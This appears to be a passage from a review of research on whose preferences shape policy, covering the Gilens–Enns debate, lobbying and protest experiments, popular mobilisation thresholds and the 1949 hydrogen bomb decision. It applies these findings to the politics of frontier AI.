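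Among proposals more popular with the affluent, and also among those more popular with the poor, 20 extra points of support from the poor go with a success rate 4 points higher. If we pool the batches and look only at support among the poor, this trend disappears, and the success rate averages 33% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of them are in favour. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a trend exists within each group but vanishes once the groups are combined.

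Enns argues that this is why Gilens found that policy ignored the poor. When Enns added a term for whether the affluent liked a proposal more than the poor did, the coefficients became 0.31 for the affluent and 0.33 for the poor. He also applied Gilens's method to a simulated country whose policy responds equally to both groups. The coefficients were 0.49 for the affluent and −0.01 for the poor, almost exactly the same as those for the real United States.

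The invented table doesn't show whether politicians listen to the poor. Its success rate is always 23% plus a fifth of the affluent's support, so the government could be ignoring the poor completely. But the figures fit equally well if both groups count equally and proposals that the affluent prefer get 4 extra points for some other reason, such as a lobby's backing. In that case, each point of support from either group would add a tenth of a point. Enns also couldn't separate the two groups' influence when he simulated a country in which only the affluent mattered, because his corrected method still showed the poor having influence. He concludes that nobody can use Gilens's data to tell the influence of different income groups apart. He adds that the combined regression in the 2014 study doesn't solve the problem, because its results are sensitive to the assumed size of the survey errors,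 which he thinks Gilens and Page overestimated.

In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires..."*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion much, since rich people still seem to rule. Enns agreed that influence probably rises steeply towards the very top of the income scale, but said that a study of the 90th percentile can't show it. They also discussed a pattern that remains after all of Enns's corrections, which is that among proposals with the same level of affluent support, those the affluent like more than the poor do are more likely to succeed.

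Gelman thought this sounded close to the usual understanding of Gilens's work. Enns doubts that the pattern shows an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor wanted to cut Medicare by $700 million, so the pattern implies that the cut was more likely to pass even though most of the affluent opposed it. He cites a suggestion by the political scientist Robert Erikson that such proposals face an easier political environment, which could include organised business, the very rich and politicians' own views. If so, the pattern reflects the influence of people whose preferences Gilens did not measure.

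Enns also compared the public as a whole with interest groups, which is easier because their positions are almost unrelated (the correlation is −0.07 for business groups). Moving from the lowest to the highest public support in the data multiplies a policy's odds of adoption by about 22, compared with about 11 for business group support. The difference is too uncertain to show which is the stronger predictor. Gilens's data are therefore decent evidence that both public opinion and business lobbying predict policy, but poor evidence about which citizens' opinions matter.

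### Countries with less private money in politics

Researchers have repeated Gilens's analysis in countries where private donations play a much smaller part in elections. Wouter Schakel studied the Netherlands, Ruben Mathisen studied Norway, and Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer studied Germany. They all found that policy followed the preferences of the better-off more closely than those of the poor. If they are right, campaign money can't be the whole explanation, and something like politicians' social background may matter more.

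Enns's criticism applies to much of this work too, because Schakel and Mathisen also restricted some of their analyses to proposals with a preference gap. Other European studies put the gap itself into the regression, and Enns objects to that as well. Suppose we assume that

chance of success = a + b × (affluent support − middle support)

For any data that yield a positive b, the equation implies that each extra point of middle-class support reduces a proposal's chances by exactly as much as an extra point of affluent support increases them.

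Studies with other designs tend to find smaller advantages for the rich. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared policy with opinion across many European countries and found a slight advantage. Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen studied both opinion and which classes gained from taxes and benefits. They found that fiscal policy mostly served middle-class interests, and that the rich had little influence except when parties representing them were in government. A middle-class majority should probably do best on fiscal policy, because people notice their taxes.

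### When opinion changes first

We can also ask whether policy changes after opinion does, instead of whose opinion it matches. Page and Robert Shapiro had done this three decades earlier in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983). They searched American surveys from 1935 to 1979 for repeated questions, found 357 significant changes in opinion, and for each tracked policy from a year before the first survey to a year after the last.

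Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 153 cases, moved in the opposite direction in 78, and did not change in 120. Another 6 cases were unclear. So when policy changed, it moved with public opinion about two-thirds of the time. Policy matched opinion more closely when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affects policy more than policy affects opinion.

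This evidence is better than a single comparison of laws with polls, because a change in policy can't have caused an earlier change in opinion. But a recession or a war could cause both. Politicians could also persuade the public and then pass the law they had wanted all along, as we would expect from Zaller's theory.

Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw followed opinion and policy in the American states from 1936 to 2014 and found that a shift in opinion moves policy only a little in any one year, though the effects add up over decades. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) estimated opinion on 39 policies in every state. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, but policy matched the majority's wishes only about half the time. If a state adopts policies only when 65% of the public supports them, for example, the public can have considerable influence even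 though the majority often doesn't get what it wants.

Christopher Wlezien, one of Branham's co-authors, had earlier compared the public to a thermostat. When the government spends more on something, people's demand for further spending falls. If regulation works the same way, a weak AI law might relieve much of the public pressure for a strong one.

### Most proposals never reach a pollster

All of these studies are biased toward issues that people have heard of, because those are the issues pollsters ask about. In *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (2014), Paul Burstein tried to avoid this bias by drawing a random sample of the policy proposals before Congress. He could find no polls on many of them. He concluded that the public can get what it wants, but mainly on the few issues that attract its attention, and that earlier researchers had overestimated its influence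 by studying mostly those issues.

Burstein did not conclude that lobbyists decide the rest, since most of the proposals attracted very little political activity of any kind. They usually failed because nobody important spent time on them. Culpepper's quiet politics is a little different; there, managers work hard on an issue that the public ignores.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three colleagues started from the lobbyists instead. They picked Washington lobbyists at random, giving more weight to the busiest, and asked each about an issue they had worked on recently. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, most of them obscure. The researchers identified everyone active on each side, added up their money, staff and connections, and followed the issues for four years.

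On about 60% of the issues, policy didn't change in those four years. When it did change, it usually changed a lot, which fits Baumgartner's earlier work with Jones on long periods of stability interrupted by sudden shifts. The side with more resources won only slightly more often than the other side. One reason is that the sides were rarely divided into rich and poor. Large companies often opposed each other, or a consumer group had a trade association and some well-placed members of Congress as allies.

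This does not show that money is useless. Existing policy already reflects earlier fights, so an industry that got a favourable rule in 1985 only had to keep it in 2000. It might spend heavily to do so, and the spending would look wasted because nothing changed. The researchers also found their issues through lobbyists, so the study would miss a large group that never organised, as in Olson's theory. The issues lobbyists worked on had little in common with the problems the public told pollsters were most important. Resources may therefore matter more in deciding which fights take place than who wins them.

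### From ordinary policy to frontier AI

The strongest pattern in this research is status quo bias, the tendency of existing policy to survive regardless of what people want. In Gilens's data, policy changes failed 60% of the time even when majorities of poor, middle-income and affluent people all favoured them. There is no obvious reason why AI should be exempt, but which side the bias helps depends on the decision. Developers can keep starting training runs if Congress does nothing, whereas a data centre that needs a county permit can't be built until the county acts. The same public opposition could therefore fail in Washington and succeed in a county, even if officials in both places cared about it equally.

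The estimates of who has influence are harder to apply to frontier AI. Every proposal in Gilens's data is a change in government policy, so the data include nothing like a chief executive's choice to train or release a model. People at the 90th income percentile are also a poor guide to founders and cabinet officials. The figures for business groups are more relevant, but they cover only proposals that pollsters chose to ask about. The public may have no opinion to measure on the technical clauses of an AI bill, and Burstein's work suggests that the public would have less influence on them.

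AI also changes much faster than the policies in these studies. Gilens allowed four years for a proposal to succeed, and Caughey and Warshaw measured responsiveness over decades. A rule that arrives four years after the public asks for it would count as a success in Gilens's data, but by then it might apply to models that nobody uses. But some of the slowness of ordinary policy comes from old agencies and industries defending old rules, and AI has fewer of these, so governments could respond faster than in the past, at least for the first few laws.

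A proper test would need many AI proposals with polls on each. The state legislatures are the most promising place to look, because Lax and Phillips's method can estimate opinion state by state. But if people in different states, such as Texas and California, feel much the same about AI, opinion can't explain why their laws differ, and researchers would have to look at who organised, who lobbied and who held office in each state.

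## Experiments and field studies of lobbying and protest

When researchers choose at random which politicians hear from donors, voters or lobbyists, they don't have to separate those groups' influence statistically. The politicians who get the message should differ from the rest only by chance, so if they then behave differently, the message probably caused it. But experimenters can usually vary only small things, such as an email or a phone call, mostly on minor bills, and they can't randomly assign close relationships such as a founder's friendship with a president.

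### Who gets the meeting

In the summer of 2013 the liberal group CREDO Action wanted members of Congress to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, asking each to meet about a dozen local CREDO members. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, put the offices into groups of three with similar voting records and districts, and picked one office from each group at random. The email to that office called the visitors "local campaign donors", and the emails to the other two called them "local constituents". All of the visitors were both donors and constituents. The emails didn't say whose campaigns they had given to.

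| Most senior person the office offered | Email said "constituents" (127 offices) | Email said "donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Groups described as donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. The counts are small, with eight groups described as donors and three described as constituents meeting a chief of staff or a member of Congress, but chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.006). The result for members of Congress alone is less certain (p = 0.07).

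Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share in each condition, and the House never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman note that there were too few cosponsors to learn much about whether the access gained through meetings changes policy. They also can't say why offices preferred donors, since staff may have hoped for money or assumed that donors knew more about the bill.

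Earlier laboratory studies seem to contradict the CREDO experiment. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) describes a study in which the political scientist Michelle Chin asked congressional staff to fill in mock schedules from a pile of meeting requests. Staff favoured constituents and gave no significant advantage to people from political action committees, which raise money for candidates. The two results are compatible, because every visitor in the CREDO experiment was a constituent. Staff may also show less favour to political action committees when they know a researcher is observing them.

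Donors may have less of an advantage where officials have less discretion. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, tested how cities in five states handled requests for public records, and found no evidence that donors got better access. Officials must follow the law when they answer a records request, whereas members of Congress can choose whom they meet. Neither experiment covered anyone like the heads of frontier AI companies. But if one word in an email can get a group a meeting with a chief of staff, someone who can spend $100 million on elections can presumably get access without emailing a scheduler.

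### Three emails and 22 phone calls

Voters can give a legislator information about what the district wants. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals before a special session in 2008. They then sent half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the other half to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

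Legislators talk to each other, so the survey results could also have reached some who were not supposed to get them. In a 2014 reanalysis, Alexander Coppock estimated that the total effect was nearly twice as large once he counted this indirect influence. He later found that a coding error had made all legislators look equally close in ideology, and he withdrew the finding in *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2016). The corrected data did not show that information had spread, so an activist who briefs one senator shouldn't count on that senator to brief the others.

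Daniel Bergan tested whether emails from constituents affect how legislators vote. A coalition in New Hampshire wanted a law for smoke-free workplaces, and he had its supporters email a randomly chosen subset of 120 legislators. In MSUToday's *Ask the expert*, he puts the effect on critical votes at about 20 percentage points. The legislators got an average of only three emails each, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Three emails mean more in New Hampshire than in most places, since a legislator there may represent only about 3,000 people.

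Bergan and Richard Cole then ran a similar experiment with Michigan's 148 state legislators in 2011. A consulting firm phoned voters, described a bill requiring schools to have anti-bullying policies, and connected willing voters to their legislator. Each legislator was meant to get 22, 33, 65 or no calls. Bergan (2015) reports in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that legislators in the groups that got calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Among these groups, the number of calls made no detectable difference. He suggests that a handful of calls is enough because state legislators hear so little about most bills, and presumes that the effect would be smaller on a well-publicised or partisan issue.

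*Writing Your Representatives* extrapolates from these two experiments to campaigns for AI safety laws. It estimates that changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. The paper reaches the second figure by scaling up by population and then doubling the result, on the guess that Congress gets more messages per head. Neither step has experimental support, and each experiment concerned a single bill that few people were watching. The estimate is more believable for a state bill on an obscure point about AI than for a federal bill that all the large developers are fighting.

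The finding about the number of calls also suggests that a small organised group can pass for a majority. If a legislator can't tell the difference, 22 callers who care about AI may get the vote they want whether or not their neighbours agree, unless a similar number of opponents also call. Public opinion would then affect the vote only through the legislator's mistaken idea of it.

### The same facts from a lobbyist

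In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments with three professional lobbyists in two state legislatures. Lobbying did not make legislators significantly more supportive in any of the experiments, although professional lobbyists ought to do better than callers because they know the subject and the legislators.

The most informative of the four studies involved 81 legislators in a southern state who were deciding whether to cosponsor 16 bills to help veterans. A disabled veteran who knew many of the legislators briefed some of them in person on randomly chosen bills, and an employee of the legislature's veterans' caucus briefed others using the same information. The veteran met 22 of his 24 legislators and had no detectable effect. The employee's briefings raised support by about four percentage points, after an adjustment because he had by chance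 been assigned more of the popular bills. The information could persuade legislators, but they seem to have trusted it more when it came from someone who worked for the legislature.

In the other three experiments, lobbyists sent letters and emails about higher education funding to about 200 legislators at a time in a northeastern state. They asked for supportive tweets, which are an odd measure of lobbying's effect if lobbying mostly works in private. In one of the three, no legislator in either group tweeted.

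All four experiments also tested lobbying on bills that had already been written. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they can help draft a clause or keep a bill off the agenda. The results are therefore compatible with Culpepper's account of quiet politics, in which managers win by writing the rules, but they count against the idea that a lobbyist can change many votes at a late stage with a good fact sheet. They also suggest that an AI company, or a campaign against one, would gain more from persuading a legislature's staff than from emailing its members.

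### What officials think the public thinks

Politicians who want to follow public opinion need to know what it is. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) collected 3,765 survey responses in 2012 and 2014 from American politicians, mainly state legislators and candidates. They asked the politicians what share of people in their district held a given view, then compared the answers with estimates from a large national survey.

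Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their districts were, by more than 20 percentage points on gun control. Republicans made the larger errors. Even where most constituents favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average believed that three in four opposed it. Politicians in more liberal districts did give more liberal estimates, but nearly everyone's estimates were too conservative.

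One likely cause of this skew is who contacts politicians. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. The timing also fits, because Broockman and Skovron found no such skew in earlier decades, when the two parties' supporters wrote about equally often. This evidence is correlational. Broockman and Skovron expected that protests against Donald Trump might shrink or reverse the skew.

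Congressional staff make similar mistakes. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed about 100 senior staffers in 2016 and found that they misjudged constituents' views on issues such as the minimum wage and repealing the Affordable Care Act. The staffers who relied most on conservative and business groups for information were the least accurate. They may have adopted the groups' beliefs about public opinion, or they may have chosen groups that already agreed with them. The sample was small, and most invited staffers did not reply.

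Mistakes of this kind matter more if correcting them changes how officials act, and the New Mexico experiment suggests that it does. But in Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, the political scientist Adam Thal says he found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents struggle financially, and that correcting them does not change their opinions. Both results could be right, because a legislator may change her vote without changing her opinion. In the same programme, Alexander Furnas reports that unelected elites, including government officials, lobbyists and journalists, overestimate how much the public agrees with them. An official who thinks that AI is a race with China may therefore sincerely believe that most voters agree.

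### Messages about AI

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023) reports an experiment on AI advocacy in which Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, to email more than 7,000 American state legislators. Some emails told a story about a person affected by AI, some gave expert information, and control emails only described the organisation. The researchers measured engagement by counting who clicked on links to further material or signed up for a webinar. Stories and expert information each raised engagement by roughly a third over the control, and neither did clearly better than the other.

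That was surprising, since one might expect expertise to win on such a technical subject. But a click is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, and the experiment took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, when few legislators had heard much about AI. An email about AI now competes with many others.

AI can also write emails to legislators. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent state legislators about 35,000 emails on six issues, some written by people and some by GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's. On three of the issues legislators answered both kinds about equally often, and on the other three the reply rate was only about two percentage points lower for GPT-3's emails. If a few emails sway a legislator because they show that somebody cared enough to write, the effect Bergan measured may disappear once legislators realise that an email may have taken no effort to write.

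Some researchers argue that talk of human extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), with 10,800 people in three online experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments measured worry just after reading, so the effect could be different when the two issues compete for attention in the news or in Congress over a longer period.

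Worry doesn't always lead to action. Magee describes a test in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Adding a paragraph about threats to the reader's food or health moved readers' opinions towards the environmentalists' views, but 13% to 15% fewer people signed a petition. Levine and Kline think that frightened people are less willing to give their time and money. If the same is true of AI, the message that does best in a poll could be the wrong one for recruiting activists.

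### Rain on the day of a protest

Large protests are harder to study because they tend to happen where people already agree with them. Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and David Yanagizawa-Drott addressed this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013) by using differences in rainfall. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. Rain kept many people at home. Among counties equally likely to have rain in April, it was mostly chance which ones had it that day, so comparing dry counties with rainy ones shows the effect of bigger rallies.

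Counties that stayed dry on the day of the Tea Party rallies later had stronger local Tea Party groups, more conservative opinions and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Each additional protester was associated with roughly seven to fourteen additional Republican votes. Representatives from districts with better weather that day also voted more conservatively in Congress. The rallies seem to have mattered mainly because people who met there kept organising, since voters were unlikely to remember one afternoon's crowd 18 months later.

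The method assumes that rain affected later politics only by shrinking the rallies. Jonathan Mellon has since collected nearly 200 other variables that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which could undermine this assumption. One rainy day seems unlikely to change much else a year and a half later. But a storm covers many neighbouring counties at once, so there are far fewer independent comparisons than counties. Madestam and colleagues checked their results against rain on other April days, which makes a chance result less likely. The Tea Party had sympathetic television coverage and a major party ready to take up its cause. A movement about AI that neither major party supported might gain much less from larger rallies.

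Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines the tactics of Black-led protests from 1960 to 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points towards the Democrats in presidential elections. Newspapers reported those protests in terms of civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, coverage and public concern shifted towards crime and order.

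For violent protests, Wasow also compared places by how much rain fell in the weeks after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. He estimates that violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5 and 7.9 points, and that it probably decided that year's presidential election. The range is wide, and only its upper part would be a large effect. His comparison of nonviolent protests doesn't use random variation such as rainfall, so those counties may have been changing anyway. Violence also doesn't always cause a backlash. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that local voters became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot.

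### When radicals help moderates

When a radical group changes the level of support for a more moderate group in the same movement, sociologists call it a radical flank effect. For example, people who blockade an AI laboratory might discredit those who lobby for modest rules, or make them look reasonable.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether radical groups increase support for moderate ones in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 people, participants read about a moderate animal rights or climate group and a second group that was either moderate or radical. People supported the moderates more when the second group used radical tactics. A radical agenda without radical tactics didn't have this effect. This seems to be because the moderates looked calmer next to people who were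 breaking the law.

Radical tactics usually reduce support for the groups that use them. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a group less when it blocked roads or damaged property.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory in 2022, when the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, London's orbital motorway. They surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else that week could explain such a small change. All of these researchers measured support for organisations, not whether a moderate group with slightly more sympathisers gets a better law.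 The experiments with legislators give little reason to expect much from sympathy that legislators' offices never hear about.

### The 3.5% rule

Activists often cite 3.5% of the population as the share a movement needs to succeed. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth made the figure famous by claiming in a 2013 talk that no government had withstood a challenge in which that share took part. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people.

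The figure comes from data that Chenoweth and Maria Stephan gathered for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They listed 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth then calculated the share of the country's population that took part at each campaign's peak, and looked for the share above which no campaign had failed.

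Chenoweth's *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020) reports two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011, where campaigns passed 3.5% and lost. Chenoweth describes the figure as a rule of thumb about the past rather than a law, and warns that organisation and momentum may matter as much as size. Few campaigns grew that large, and most successful campaigns involved fewer people. People also join a revolt when the government already looks likely to fall, so large crowds may partly result from approaching success.

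The 3.5% rule about revolutions would be a poor guide to AI policy even if it held perfectly. A dictator needs soldiers and police to obey, and they are likely to see their own relatives in a crowd of 3.5% of the country. A march doesn't take away the engineers, chips, electricity and investors that an AI developer needs. In a democracy, both sides of an issue can bring out 3.5% of the population, so that turnout can't guarantee success. Smaller protests can also have an effect. By Madestam and colleagues' count, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended the Tea Party rallies, at most 0.3% of Americans, and the rallies still appear to have changed votes in Congress.

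### The 25% tipping point

A second popular number comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Andrea Baronchelli put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, paired players saw a photograph of a stranger's face and each suggested a name for it without conferring. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they did not. After enough rounds with changing partners, everyone in a group settled on the same name.

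The researchers then added confederates who always gave a different name and made up between 15% and 35% of the group. When the confederates were below about 25%, the old name survived. At about 25% or more, they converted most of the others. In one group, a single person made the difference between failure and success, as in Granovetter's riot. The researchers had predicted a threshold near 25% from a mathematical model. In that model, the threshold rises if people remember more past rounds, so 25% isn't a universal threshold.

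The players only wanted to match and had no reason to care which name won, so they switched as soon as the new name looked more likely to pay. Nobody organised to defend the old one, and no player could overrule the rest. Only a few disputes about frontier AI are like this. If a quarter of the safety researchers at several companies insisted on one format for reporting dangerous behaviour in models, the others might well adopt it, because a shared format helps everyone. But if they wanted their companies to stop training new models, they would be asking colleagues to give up money and a project they believe in, which Centola's players never had to do.

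## Weapons and gene splicing: decisions by committees and expert networks

Researchers can't randomly assign countries to build a new weapon or not, so the best evidence on how such decisions are made is usually the minutes, letters and diaries of the people involved, which governments often keep secret for decades. Historians can use these records to work out who was present, what each person knew, and when somebody changed their mind.

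### Whether to build the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, earlier than most American officials expected. Some physicists wanted to respond with a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. The Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian body chaired by David Lilienthal, ran the whole American atomic programme, so no company had a formal say.

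The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort. Eight of them met on 29 and 30 October. They consulted diplomats, intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. One member, Lee DuBridge, later testified that Oppenheimer withheld his own view until everyone else had spoken.

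None of the eight would endorse the all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee's *Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (1949) gives their reasons. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But they objected that its size had no upper limit, since anyone who could ignite the fuel could keep adding more, and that its main use would be to kill civilians in huge numbers. They still asked, in the same report, for more atomic weapons for use on the battlefield.

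Six members wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the Super. They argued that building it would not deter the Soviets from doing the same, and that America's atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge first. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

The majority opposed the programme itself, though people often remember its advice as opposing only a crash programme. At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, a lawyer asked Oppenheimer whether the majority had opposed only a crash programme. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* gives his answer: "No. It opposed the program." He also said that the opposition was never meant to be permanent. The committee was also a little less united than it looked. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written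 that he could not bring himself to conclude that the country should hold back.

The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were already lobbying officials and members of Congress for the Super. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to President Truman repeatedly in support of it. The commission split three to two against the weapon. Lewis Strauss, one of the two in favour, argued in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, which Atomic Archive has published, that the Kremlin would not believe an American promise to abstain. He added that until everyone disarmed, the country needed the most potent weapons it could make.

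In a memorandum that the State Department later printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told Truman that they could not settle the question among themselves. In November he gave the question to a committee of three: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Johnson and Lilienthal got on so badly that the three hardly ever met, and Acheson dealt with each separately. They reached agreement by narrowing the question. The commission would find out whether the weapon was feasible, while the State and Defense Departments reviewed all of American strategy. Lilienthal signed, although he thought the review should come first.

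The three men saw the risk in this compromise. In their recommendation, which the National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes, they raised the question of whether a feasibility programme "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". It largely did, since Truman approved preparations for production in March 1950, before the strategic review reached him in April.

The three men saw Truman on 31 January 1950, for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when they said yes, he said there was no choice. Lilienthal recorded in his diary that he began to explain his doubts and Truman cut him off. Truman said he had no real alternative because there had been so much talk in Congress and elsewhere.

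Public discussion of the hydrogen bomb had started by accident in November, when Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado mentioned the weapon on television, and by January newspapers were reporting the dispute. The advisers had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy, but it kept most of their report secret until 1974, so the public did not see their arguments. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman told Americans only that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including this one. According to Nonproarchive's *Page 4 from Truman* (2023), he wrote to Lilienthal the same day asking that officials make no further comment.

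A Gallup poll soon afterwards found a large majority in favour of building the bomb, so the policy matched public opinion. The public had much less influence on the decision than that match suggests. Most people heard about the question late and in fragments, though if Lilienthal's diary is right, Truman did worry about how they and Congress would react to a refusal. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged the advice against building the bomb basically correct. He thought the country could have waited without much danger.

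The advisers lost even though they were eminent and nearly unanimous, partly because Truman could find other eminent physicists who disagreed with them. He also seems to have based his decision on a question about the Soviets, on which physicists had no special authority. If officials come to see frontier AI as a race with China, AI researchers who warn against the next training run would have the same problem.

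### The same scientists in 1945

Four years earlier, some of the same people had advised on whether to use the atomic bomb. In May 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, set up an eight-man Interim Committee of officials and scientists. On 1 June it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Four physicists advising the committee, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, then reported that they could think of no harmless demonstration likely to end the war.

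Other scientists on the project, mainly in Chicago, wanted a demonstration first. About 70 of them signed a petition to Truman, but officials did not pass it on. The public and most of Congress knew nothing about any of this.

Oppenheimer, Fermi and Harvard's president, Conant, took part in both decisions, Conant as a member of both committees. Officials took their advice in 1945, when it supported what officials already intended to do, but Truman overruled it in 1949, when it didn't. Someone who saw only the 1945 records could easily conclude that these scientists were powerful.

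### When leaders pick their experts

According to the theory of expert networks, or epistemic communities, scientists should have more influence when they agree with each other. In his *Introduction* (1992) to a collection of case studies, the political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want. Their shared beliefs about causes distinguish them from an interest group. Haas argues that if new evidence undermined those beliefs, the experts would withdraw from the debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. Many real groups of experts probably don't meet this standard.

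By this definition, American physicists in 1949 were not a single network, since Teller and Oppenheimer could mostly agree on the physics of fusion while wanting opposite policies. Experts who sign a joint statement about the dangers of AI but disagree about the remedy would not qualify either. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, turns this into a testable hypothesis that the more cohesive a network is, the more influence it should have.

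Haas also describes how to check whether a network had influence. Researchers should identify its members and establish what they believed from their early publications and testimony. They should then trace whom the members talked to and find out which options officials dropped as a result. They should also look for other explanations, and compare governments where the network was active with those where it was not.

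The last step matters because leaders may pick the experts who suit them. Truman could have cited Teller for one decision and Oppenheimer for the other. Haas accepts that politicians sometimes want advice only to justify a policy they have already chosen, and that they can blame the experts if it goes wrong. But he argues that after a shock, leaders often do not know which policy would serve their interests, so they have no fixed preference for the experts to endorse. He adds that experts whom a leader brings in for show may still steer policy in a direction the leader did not intend.

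Both are plausible, but evidence for Haas would have to come from a leader who adopted a policy we would not have expected from his earlier views. A president who appoints sympathetic advisers and gets the policy he wanted doesn't count. A study in Haas's own collection also suggests a limit. John Ikenberry found that the British and American economists who helped design the postwar monetary system could agree only on matters away from the main political fights.

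### From strategic theory to the 1972 treaty

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's missiles. Most people would find this agreement bizarre, so the treaty is a good place to look for the influence of a theory.

The theory came from strategists such as the economist Thomas Schelling. If each side has enough missiles to destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack, neither gains anything by attacking first. If one side then builds a missile defence good enough to stop a small attack but not a large one, it could strike first, destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and hope to shoot down the rest. The enemy can work this out too, so it builds more missiles or fires early in a crisis. On this reasoning, defences can make war more likely, and both sides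 are safer if they limit them.

Emanuel Adler, in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), argues that an American expert network turned this theory into the treaty. He describes the network as an alliance of factions, in which some members thought that wars came from clashing national interests and others thought that weapons themselves caused tension. They could work together because both factions wanted arms control in the short term. By his account, the network's members produced the technical knowledge, helped persuade Congress, thought through the American bargaining positions and passed the ideas on to the Soviets, partly through private meetings of scientists.

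The timing gives some support to his claim. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, flatly rejected the argument when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to him. Five years later his government signed a treaty that embodied it. Schelling also believed that the network had influenced McNamara, though he was judging the influence of his own work. In 1970 he told The Harvard Crimson that the United States might have built a missile defence years earlier "except that something got into Secretary McNamara".

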